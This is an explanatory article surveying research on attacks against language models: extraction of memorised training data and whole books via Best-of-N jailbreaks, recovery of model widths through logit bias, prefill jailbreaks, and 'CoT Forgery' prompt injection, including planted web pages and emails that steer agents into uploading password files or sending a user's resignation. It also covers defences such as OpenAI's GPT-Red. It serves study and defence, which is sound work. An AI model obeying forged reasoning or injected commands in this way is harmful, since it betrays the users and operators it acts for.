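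Fine-tuning raised the share of output tokens that belonged to memorised training data from 0.08% to 16.9% for GPT-3.5, and from 0.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4. The experiments cost $3 and $30. A fine-tuned GPT-4 also reproduced parts of several New York Times articles. These attacks date from late 2023 and early 2024, around when OpenAI was adding its repetition filters, and they needed no repeated words. Nasr and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had patched their divergence attack but that the general problem remained. They thought the fine-tuning attack would be harder to patch without significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

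Another experiment from the 2023 paper shows that ordinary testing can miss memorised text. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced all of them before. The less conversational gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%.

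OpenAI's filters were still useful, because fewer people will extract someone's phone number if it takes more effort. But after January 2024, a failed repetition attack showed only that the filter worked.

### Whole books in an open-weight model

For a while, models seemed unable to reproduce passages much longer than phone numbers and web boilerplate. In *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023) got several models to output the first page or two of Harry Potter books, and GPT-4 to output all of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, a short children's book by Dr. Seuss. They rarely got longer passages.

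*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports over 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 open-weight models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced nearly the whole book.

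The experiment is also deterministic because the researchers could control how the model chose each token. Anyone who repeats it with the same weights should get the same book.

### The same books in four closed models

Closed models have filters and refusal training that Llama's raw weights lack, so the result didn't automatically apply to them. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether it held for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They chose 13 books, mostly ones that Llama was already known to have memorised. Eleven of the 13 were still in copyright in the US.

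The attack had two phases. In the first, the researchers gave the model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so for those two the researchers used Best-of-N, an automated jailbreak that sends many randomly altered versions of an instruction until one succeeds. In the second phase, they kept asking the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book.

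To measure the result, they calculated near-verbatim recall:

recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book, and m is the number of those words that the model reproduced in long matching passages, in the right order. Their program joined matching stretches separated by small differences and threw away any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. This is much stricter than the 38-word standard, and it probably misses some real copying. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

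| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Recall | Longest passage | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the experiments, however, recovered no more than 10% of a book.

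Each row of the table shows the best single run that Ahmed and colleagues observed, with settings tuned for that model, so the table should not be read as a ranking. They explicitly decline to say which model memorises most. GPT-4.1's recall is low because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the team started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, it recovered more text. GPT-4.1 may therefore have stored much more of the book than the 4.0% recovered in the run shown.

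Gemini did have safeguards, despite the description "none needed". In early tests, its API stopped returning text after a while and pointed to documentation about the recitation of copyrighted material. The team changed the settings and reworded its requests until these interruptions mostly stopped. Those changes were milder than sending thousands of garbled prompts, but an ordinary reader wouldn't make them either.

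The team also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, long after the models' training data ended. The first phase failed on all four models, as expected if the other books had come from memory. Even without this test, the evidence that books can be extracted is very strong, because the models couldn't have produced thousands of words of Harry Potter in the right order by chance. But the table reports the best runs on books chosen as easy targets, so it doesn't measure how often extraction succeeds in general.

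### What the companies did in 90 days

Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025. The first three acknowledged the report. The paper mentions no acknowledgement from xAI and doesn't describe what any of the companies said or whether they planned a fix.

On November 29, the team noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface. When the waiting period ended on December 9, the attack still worked on some of the systems, but the paper doesn't say which ones.

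The withdrawal of Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been unrelated to the report, especially since the team ran its experiments through the API, not the chat interface. Withdrawing a model also leaves the books in its weights.

This provides much less evidence than the Dropbox case. Outsiders can't tell from the paper whether any of the companies changed a filter in response. Anyone who later finds that the attack fails on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, won't know whether it was already failing on December 9.

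Outsiders also can't read most of the evidence. The team released full comparisons of Claude's output with the original text for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but not long passages from books in copyright. For Harry Potter, readers must rely on the team's measurements, although anyone can check the related result on Llama.

### Are the outputs representative?

After the 2023 attack, The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* asked whether courts would see extraction as a security issue or as a function of the system. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that year over the use of its articles, and OpenAI argued in response that verbatim outputs are rare and come from manipulated prompts.

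This is quite plausible as a description of normal use. A user who asks for help with a cover letter will not receive the text of *1984*. ChatGPT recited very little training data when Nasr and colleagues gave it random snippets, and *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* points out that about a hundred million people were using it every week without anyone noticing how much it could emit.

But a model can store text even if it rarely produces it in normal use. ChatGPT had certainly memorised the passages it failed to complete in the 2023 test, because the team had already extracted them from ChatGPT. The passages couldn't have come from the prompt, which asked ChatGPT to repeat one word and didn't contain a stranger's email signature. Ahmed and colleagues likewise argue that even an adversarial request couldn't have extracted text from books if the models hadn't memorised it in training.

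Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, separates the questions of memorisation, extraction and market substitution. Memorisation is a fact about the model, extraction is a fact about its outputs, and market substitution, a concept from copyright law, concerns whether people would use a copy instead of paying for the original. OpenAI's argument fails on memorisation but has some force on market substitution, because a publisher loses few sales to a method that takes $120 and hundreds of requests per book. Cooper and colleagues had themselves observed that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book".

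The results for Gemini and Grok fit OpenAI's argument less well. Extraction began without a jailbreak, and the second phase cost less than $10 for each model. Extracting a book this way still takes deliberate effort, but it's a stretch to describe a plain request to continue a text as manipulation. Ahmed and colleagues leave open how much adversarial prompting should matter in law, and note that a court might also ask whether a company made reasonable efforts to prevent copying.

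The rulings up to January 2026 didn't settle how the law should treat a model that reproduces nearly a whole novel after a jailbreak. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, with limitations. Fair use is the American exception that allows some copying without permission. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial parts of their books, so neither judge had to decide that question.

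A German court went further in a case that GEMA, a music rights society, brought against OpenAI. It found that both the extracted outputs and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. If the stored text is a copy, it matters much less how rarely the model outputs it. Ahmed and colleagues cite this as a case where simple prompts were enough to extract the text, so the judges didn't have to consider a jailbreak either. OpenAI appealed. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues still listed extraction among the issues before the courts in copyright cases, including the one brought by the Times.

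### When researchers claim too much

People who want to prove memorisation can also overstate it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, then gave each model detailed plot summaries of excerpts from a book and asked it to write the excerpts in the author's style. It reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, a co-author of the other extraction papers from 2023 to 2026, published a critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the result in court.

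Cooper mainly objects to the measure, which counts any match of five or more words, although the usual minimum is about 37, and pools the matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt. The summaries also contain names, events and sometimes exact phrases from the book. The paper removes matches of five or more words that appear in the prompt, but a good model could still rearrange the remaining words into text that matches the original.

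The paper's own numbers show that this problem is real. For Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, GPT-4o scored 6.3% before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, which the paper used as a comparison, it scored 19.4%, yet its longest verbatim passage was only 18 words. The paper describes extraction in this comparison as near zero, so it would be inconsistent to treat a similar score elsewhere as evidence that a model has memorised a fifth of a book.

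*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that the amount of information in a summary doesn't predict how much text comes out, which counts against the worry about leaks. But it doesn't show how high the score would be for a book the model had never seen. Cooper suggests running the whole procedure on books published after the training data ended, as Ahmed and colleagues did with a novel from July 2025.

Cooper accepts the long passages, up to about 460 consecutive words, as genuine extraction. The paper therefore gives good evidence that fine-tuning can make models reproduce memorised text, but not that any of the models had memorised 85–90% of a book.

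## Fixes that remove an interface feature: output probabilities and prefilled answers

OpenAI answered the repeated-word attack with a filter. A developer can also remove the interface feature that an attack depends on, which stops the attack however the attacker words the request. But everyone else who used the feature loses it too, including people who were studying the model.

OpenAI and Google restricted output probabilities in 2024, and Anthropic stopped supporting prefilled answers on new models in 2026.

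### How output scores reveal a model's width

In the first episode, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could calculate part of a closed model's weights from the numbers its API returned. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who worked on this paper, had also worked on the repeated-word attack.

Before a language model picks a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. The length of this list is the model's width, d. The model then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary:

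z = W · h

The result, z, contains one score (a logit) per token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. Each list of scores has v numbers, but the model can only produce lists that are combinations of the d columns of W.

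Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| Third | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column can work out that the third list is twice the second minus the first. Every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two lists, so the width must be two. For a real model, an attacker collects several thousand lists and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make this count slightly inexact, so the team used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each independent direction contributes. The contributions drop sharply after the number of directions reaches the width.

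The same calculation also recovers W, but only up to an unknown transformation. If G is any invertible d × d matrix, a model with the matrix W · G and hidden vectors G⁻¹ · h gives the same scores, so an attacker can't tell from the scores which matrix is real.

No company's API returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also had a setting called logit bias, which let a customer add up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens. Customers used it to ban or encourage particular words. An attacker could use it to push any four tokens into the top five, next to the token R that was already the likeliest. If B is the bias and y stands for the reported log-probabilities, then for each of the four tokens i:

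zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

For instance, if the bias is 100 and the reported difference is 97, the token's real score is 3 below R's. The attacker gets the whole list of scores by working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

### What the researchers recovered and what they withheld

The team first tested the method on six open models, whose widths are public. For five of them, the estimated width was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, which the team traced to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions. The recovered matrices also closely matched the real ones after the best-fitting transformation, with errors between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix.

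Carlini and colleagues then attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They also considered Google's PaLM 2 vulnerable, but they did not have permission to attack it and reported no results for it.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
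| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures, and the team agreed and deleted the data from the attack. The paper's text reports that the attack extracted the whole matrix from all five models, but its table marks that step as not carried out on the last three, to protect the weights.

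The withheld figures did not stay very secret, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published the same idea in the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They had collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0125, between February 1 and 19. The number of independent lists was between 4,600 and 4,650. Widths are usually powers of two, and faulty outputs can only push the count up, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096.

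This is a sensible guess, but a much weaker result than the one OpenAI confirmed. It is right only if about 500 of the lists were faulty, and the paper cites no confirmation from OpenAI. The number that OpenAI did confirm is not available to readers.

### The change to the interface

According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the vulnerable companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited queries that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had nothing to change because it had never offered logit bias.

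At OpenAI, the bias still influenced which token the model picked, but the API now returned the log-probabilities from before the bias was applied, so an attacker could no longer push a token into the list and read its score. *llm api probs*, a tutorial on a related method, now carries a notice that the change made it obsolete.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that both companies had modified their APIs in response to the attack, but some customers still had to work out the reason for themselves. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user found that code from a month earlier no longer had the intended effect. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user blamed the change on research into extracting training data, and someone replied that this research had come out months too early to be the cause.

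The fix made the attack more expensive but not impossible. An attacker can still raise a token's bias step by step until the model outputs that token, then infer the token's score from the bias required. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who can't combine the two features pays about ten times as much. Finlayson and colleagues, using a less efficient method, estimated that mapping a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $16,384 without log-probabilities and $512 with them. They also pointed out that one person could pay this once and publish the result.

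The relation between width and scores also hasn't changed, because it comes from the model's design. Anyone can still demonstrate it on Pythia or LLaMA.

As a side effect, the change disabled two published attacks that had used logit bias to guide their search for a jailbreak, as Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) note in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. But their own attack on GPT-4o needed only the ordinary log-probabilities, which OpenAI still returned. They changed a suffix at random, kept the changes that made an agreeable first word more likely, and succeeded on all 50 forbidden requests.

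### Prefilled answers

Prefilling lets a programmer write the beginning of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic used to recommend it in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, which called it a "powerful technique" for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format such as JSON, or keeping Claude in character during role-play.

Prefilling also made jailbreaking much easier. The 2023 suffixes worked by getting a model to begin its answer with agreement, but an attacker with prefilling can write that beginning directly.

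Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a 100% success rate with prefilling on five Claude models, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They broke Claude 3 Sonnet with a transfer attack developed on GPT-4 Turbo instead. They combined prefilling with a hand-written prompt, so the success rate isn't due to prefilling alone. GPT-4 judged the answers and wrongly counted several from Claude 2.1 as successes.

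In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested plain prefilling on three small open models, which refused more than 93% of forbidden requests without an attack. They tried three simple openings per request and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rates were 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. Gemma often started to comply and then refused, which may explain its lower rate. The experiment took about 7 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 64 hours for their GCG suffixes, which worked far less often.

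Larger tests had similar results. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) examines many recent open models and describes the weakness as systematic. In Trend Micro's *Sockpuppeting* (2026), Kien Do, a developer at the security company, tested 11 models from four providers, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model that accepted a prefill was at least partly vulnerable. The highest success rate was only 15.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because Do used a different attack, this can't show that closed models had improved since 2024.

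Three of the 11 models were out of reach because their APIs rejected prefilled answers. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Mythos Preview and all models from Claude 4.6 onwards also return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. The block also applies to customers who use Claude through Google's cloud. In *Bug*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes sessions that ran normally at first, then crashed with this error.

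### Did Anthropic remove prefilling for safety?

Anthropic hasn't quite said so. Its documentation gives the practical reason that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it" because its models now follow instructions well enough.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, comes closer. It announces the removal as "part of a change to our API" and in the next sentence calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". The announcement appears in a list of safety findings, so safety was very probably part of the reason. But Anthropic never writes that it removed prefilling because of misuse, and neither document mentions any of the published attacks.

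Anthropic gave a more direct reason for restricting another part of its API. During a long task, programs send back an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning. Since August 31, 2026, the API has rejected this record if the surrounding conversation has changed. Anthropic said such changes were a common technique for illicit distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's output.

One common use listed in the documentation on prefilling was to "steer around unnecessary refusals". This is technically the same as a jailbreak. The only difference is whether Claude was right to refuse, which an API can't easily detect.

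### What auditors lose

Researchers can often estimate a missing probability by counting how often a word appears in many answers, but this is slow. Suppose an auditor studying bias wants to compare two words that a model would use next with probabilities of 0.3% and 0.1%. Before March 2024, the auditor could have used logit bias to bring both words into OpenAI's list and calculated their probabilities from a query or two. The forum user whose code stopped working had similarly used logit bias to keep a chosen set of words in the list. By counting, the auditor would find about three examples of one word and one of the other in 1,000 answers, far too few to tell the two probabilities apart.

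OpenAI partly offset the loss. Around the same time, forum users noticed that the API now listed the 20 most likely tokens instead of five, which helps with common words but not rare ones.

Memorisation is even harder to measure by counting. The probability that a model will continue a passage word for word is the product of the probabilities of each token. If each of the next 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so an auditor would see it about once in 200 answers. OpenAI's API could once return log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt, so an auditor could submit the passage and calculate this figure from a single query. Carlini and colleagues report that in 2023 OpenAI removed the combination of settings that allowed this.

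The scores can also serve as a model's signature, as Finlayson and colleagues showed with saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training. One copy's scores could not have come from the others. An auditor could use the signature to catch a company that secretly resells somebody else's open model, or to detect an unannounced update.

Prefilling is useful in audits of bias and memorisation. A bias auditor can write "Answer:" into the reply so that the model has to choose an option instead of evading the question. Anthropic's structured outputs, which hold answers to a fixed format, should cover this use. They don't replace prefilling in a memorisation test, where the auditor writes half a passage into the reply and checks whether the model finishes it. Anthropic suggests putting the unfinished text in the user's message and asking Claude to continue, but a conversational model may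 not continue text in a request as it would text in its own reply. ChatGPT rarely completed memorised passages when Nasr and colleagues asked it to.

### Whether removal is worth it

Developers have a good case for removing prefilling. Prefilling gives attackers an easy and direct way to get forbidden answers, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis argue that ordinary filters offer limited protection against it. They advise companies with closed models to restrict or clean up what users write into the model's side of a conversation.

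The alternative to removing prefilling is to train models to resist it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that cut the average success rate of prefilling attacks on five open models from 49.6% to 21.7%. On three of them it fell to 5.5% or less, so the other two must have remained quite vulnerable. Removing the feature is more reliable, but customers can still invent earlier exchanges in which Claude appears to have cooperated, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 remains somewhat vulnerable to that.

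The case against logit bias is weaker. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning a model's last layer, and they thought the attack was unlikely to extend directly to the whole model. They were more worried that outsiders could steal any weights at all, and that later attacks might recover more.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies didn't need to change anything, and preferred to see the leak as a feature. They wrote that a competitor can't use a model's width to build a better model, and that customers have more reason to trust a company when they can check what they are paying for.

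But scores can reveal more than facts about the model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes that the query hadn't asked about. The two jailbreak methods that stopped working in 2024 had also done more obvious harm than anyone could do with the 4,096 figure. OpenAI's compromise, which kept both features but separated them, therefore seems reasonable, though it hindered audits of rare words.

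Carlini and colleagues also described a defence in which the developer adds fake dimensions to the last layer and fills them with random noise, so that the model appears wider than it is. They demonstrated this on GPT-2 Small, making its 768 dimensions look like 1,024. This would have been worse for outside researchers than removing a feature, because they might never discover that their measurement was false, whereas they can see when a feature is missing.

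Removing a feature also makes it harder for outsiders to test whether the model is still vulnerable. If a prefilled request to Claude Opus 4.6 fails, the error shows only that the API rejected it. The model itself might resist prefilling or be as vulnerable to it as its predecessors, and only Anthropic can find out. By contrast, anyone can measure the improvement in the open models from the training experiment.

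Anthropic left prefilling in place on its earlier models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was still among its current models in late 2026, accepts prefilled answers, so researchers can keep testing the old attack on it until Anthropic retires the model. OpenAI's 2024 change, by contrast, applied to models that customers were already using, so researchers could not repeat the cheap version of the measurement on GPT-3.5 Turbo after March 3.

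## Forged reasoning: a weakness explained on gpt-oss and tested on GPT-5

Prefilling let attackers write the start of a model's answer. Without it, an attacker can still send an ordinary message containing text that looks as if the model wrote it. In 2025 this worked on several OpenAI models. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested the attack on both open and closed models, then examined the internals of the open ones to find out why it works.

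### Fake notes in the model's own style

A chatbot receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages it has fetched and its own earlier answers as one long text. The company's software puts tags around each part to mark its role, and the roles carry different authority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and a web page should only supply information. Reasoning models have another role for the chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers. The model should rely on these notes, since they would otherwise be of little use.

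The attack, which Ye and colleagues call CoT Forgery, exploits that trust. They had a second language model write fake notes in the target's usual style, with the conclusion that company policy allowed the request. They then put the notes in the user's message and sent it once.

In a test on 313 forbidden requests, forged reasoning worked more than 80% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight models, and on o4-mini, a closed one. On three sizes of GPT-5, it worked 17% to 52% of the time. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks worked 0–4% of the time.

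The figures for standard jailbreaks come from OpenAI's own reports, so they aren't directly comparable with the other figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the fake notes and judged the answers, and it wasn't instructed to check whether a harmful answer was correct. But chance can't explain the increase, because with 313 requests the margin of error on the GPT-5 rates is only about five percentage points.

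The forgery also worked on agents. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise 100 web pages, each hiding a command to upload a file of passwords and keys. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56–70% of the time.

### Style mattered more than argument

The fake notes worked about as often with absurd reasons as with plausible ones (60% against 63%). One absurd reason was that the policy allowed drug recipes for users wearing green.

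The style of the forged notes mattered far more. When Ye and colleagues had the second model rewrite each note in ordinary prose with the same argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If absurd arguments work as well as plausible ones, any weakening of the argument in the rewrite can't explain much of that fall.

The attack succeeded less often on every model tested, including the closed ones. This is the best evidence about why the attack worked on GPT-5, because it comes from changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect on GPT-5 itself.

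A finer breakdown on gpt-oss-20b suggests that sentence structure matters most. Changing only the sentence structure cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 26%. However, the paper elsewhere reports a rate above 80% for the same model and doesn't explain why the 61% baseline is lower.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

To look inside the models, Ye and colleagues built what they call role probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden vector at a given token and estimates some property of the text. Here the property is the role. For a hidden vector h, the probe gives role r the probability

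P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights w and the constants b. The probability for the chain-of-thought role is the token's "CoTness", and the probability for the user role is its "Userness".

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of all five roles in turn. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. In real conversations, text in user tags usually also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn the style instead of the tag.

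They then applied it to a conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. When they deleted all the tags, it was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85% again, and the Userness of the reasoning was 2%. The tags made almost no difference to the model's internal representation of the text, which depended on how the text sounded.

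The effect held across conversations and models. On four open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, users' messages still averaged 76–88% Userness after the researchers had tagged them as tool output.

In the attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the forged notes had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewriting the notes in ordinary prose lowered the average to 29%. Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 attempts, half of which used rewritten notes, by CoTness, and found that the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Part of this rise only repeats the earlier result, because the rewritten notes had both lower CoTness and lower success.

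A second experiment avoids most of this problem. Ye and colleagues kept one malicious command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates, some of which declared that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command's Userness was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role the template declared. In their regression, a ten-percentage-point increase in Userness raised the odds of success by about 80%.

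### What the probes can't show about GPT-5

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these measurements on GPT-5. A probe needs the model's hidden vectors, which the API doesn't return. Training the probe also requires putting text inside the reasoning tags, and Ye and colleagues explain on their project page that only people who run a model themselves can do this. If a user types such a tag into a closed chatbot, the company's software neutralises it.

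The tests on closed models therefore show that the forgery worked on o4-mini and GPT-5, how often it worked, and that its success depended on style. It remains an inference that GPT-5 internally represented the fake notes as its own reasoning, because it could have represented them correctly as the user's text and followed them anyway. Ye and colleagues themselves criticise earlier studies of model outputs for being unable to tell these two possibilities apart.

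The inference is still a good one. OpenAI built all six models, and its safety training taught both gpt-oss and o4-mini to reason about policy before answering. The unmodified attack also succeeded 74–92% of the time on GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2, which come from three Chinese companies. But the largest model the researchers probed has about 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work.

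The evidence from the open models can still be checked however GPT-5 changes. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025), and Ye and colleagues published their code, including notebooks for training the probes. Anyone can rerun the tomato conversation in ten years and check the 85% figure. The 17–52% range on GPT-5 is much harder to check because the paper lists the closed models without snapshot dates.

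Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, have already found related weaknesses in the open model gpt-oss-20b. They attacked it with text that imitated compliant reasoning and found it very robust overall, but with exploitable failures in its chain of thought.

### When OpenAI learned of the attack

OpenAI learned of the attack months before the paper came out in March 2026, because Ye and Cui had developed it for an OpenAI contest. On August 5, 2025, the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI invited the public to look for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, with a prize fund of $500,000, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Ye and Cui's entry was one of the winners.

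Nils Durner, another contestant, described the closing symposium, which an OpenAI researcher hosted. Durner writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the entry already included a classifier trained on the model's activations and showed that the attack also worked on o4-mini. So in 2025 OpenAI had the attack, an early version of the explanation, and evidence that a closed model was vulnerable.

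OpenAI has not publicly replied to the paper, and it didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about the results for its article *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026). Neither the paper nor the project page mentions a separate report to the company about GPT-5, an agreed delay or a promised fix.

OpenAI did publish figures for a very similar attack. Its blog post *GPT-Red* (July 15, 2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its own models. The post reports that an early version found a "novel class" of attacks called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't mention Ye and Cui or the contest.

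The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the GPT-Red team described this as a class of attack it had never seen. A very similar attack had won OpenAI's own contest, though the team may well not have seen it, since large companies don't always pass on what they learn. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI researchers say GPT-Red found the attack at around the same time as the contest. The blog post doesn't give a date for the discovery.

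The 95% isn't comparable with the 17–52% on GPT-5, because GPT-Red refines its attacks by trying them on the target, while Ye and colleagues sent each forgery once. OpenAI gives only the first and last figures, so it is unclear which of the models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 brought most of the improvement.

### Does training against attacks fix the cause?

On their project page, Ye and colleagues agree that the leading closed models now mostly resist CoT Forgery. They had predicted this in the paper's appendix, but they don't think it solves the underlying problem.

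Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a malicious command in a web page. It can register that the command came from a web page, which has no authority to give orders, or it can recognise the command as a known type of attack. Only the first protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. They argue that current models rely on the second, which creates a "perpetual whack-a-mole problem". Their evidence is that the probes show models perceive roles badly, and that skilled human attackers had nearly always succeeded against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

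Ye and colleagues also think this kind of defence has a drawback. If a model learns to distrust text that sounds like its reasoning, but can't tell whose reasoning it is, it has to distrust its own as well. It will then act on its reasoning less consistently, and people who read the reasoning will be less able to predict what it will do. The project page suggests that closed models now resist the forgery in this way. But Ye and colleagues haven't probed those models, so they are inferring what happens inside them from how they behave.

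OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. In *GPT-Red*, the technical paper behind the blog post, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write that models trained on a fixed set of attacks "can quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns" in it. They therefore use an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, to keep generating new attacks. In each round of training, GPT-Red gets a scenario and a malicious goal, tries attacks on a defending model, and submits its best one. It earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't do well just by refusing everything. Both models learn from the result, and GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders improve.

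OpenAI also has better access to its models than outside attackers do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier automated attacker for its web browser, Atlas. The attacker could read the target's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email that made the browser's agent send the user's resignation to the CEO instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and rolled it out to all Atlas users.

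In the reported results, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. These scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it hadn't simply memorised them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities. But the 0.05% measures resistance to the same attacker that helped train the model, and a person with a different idea might succeed more often.

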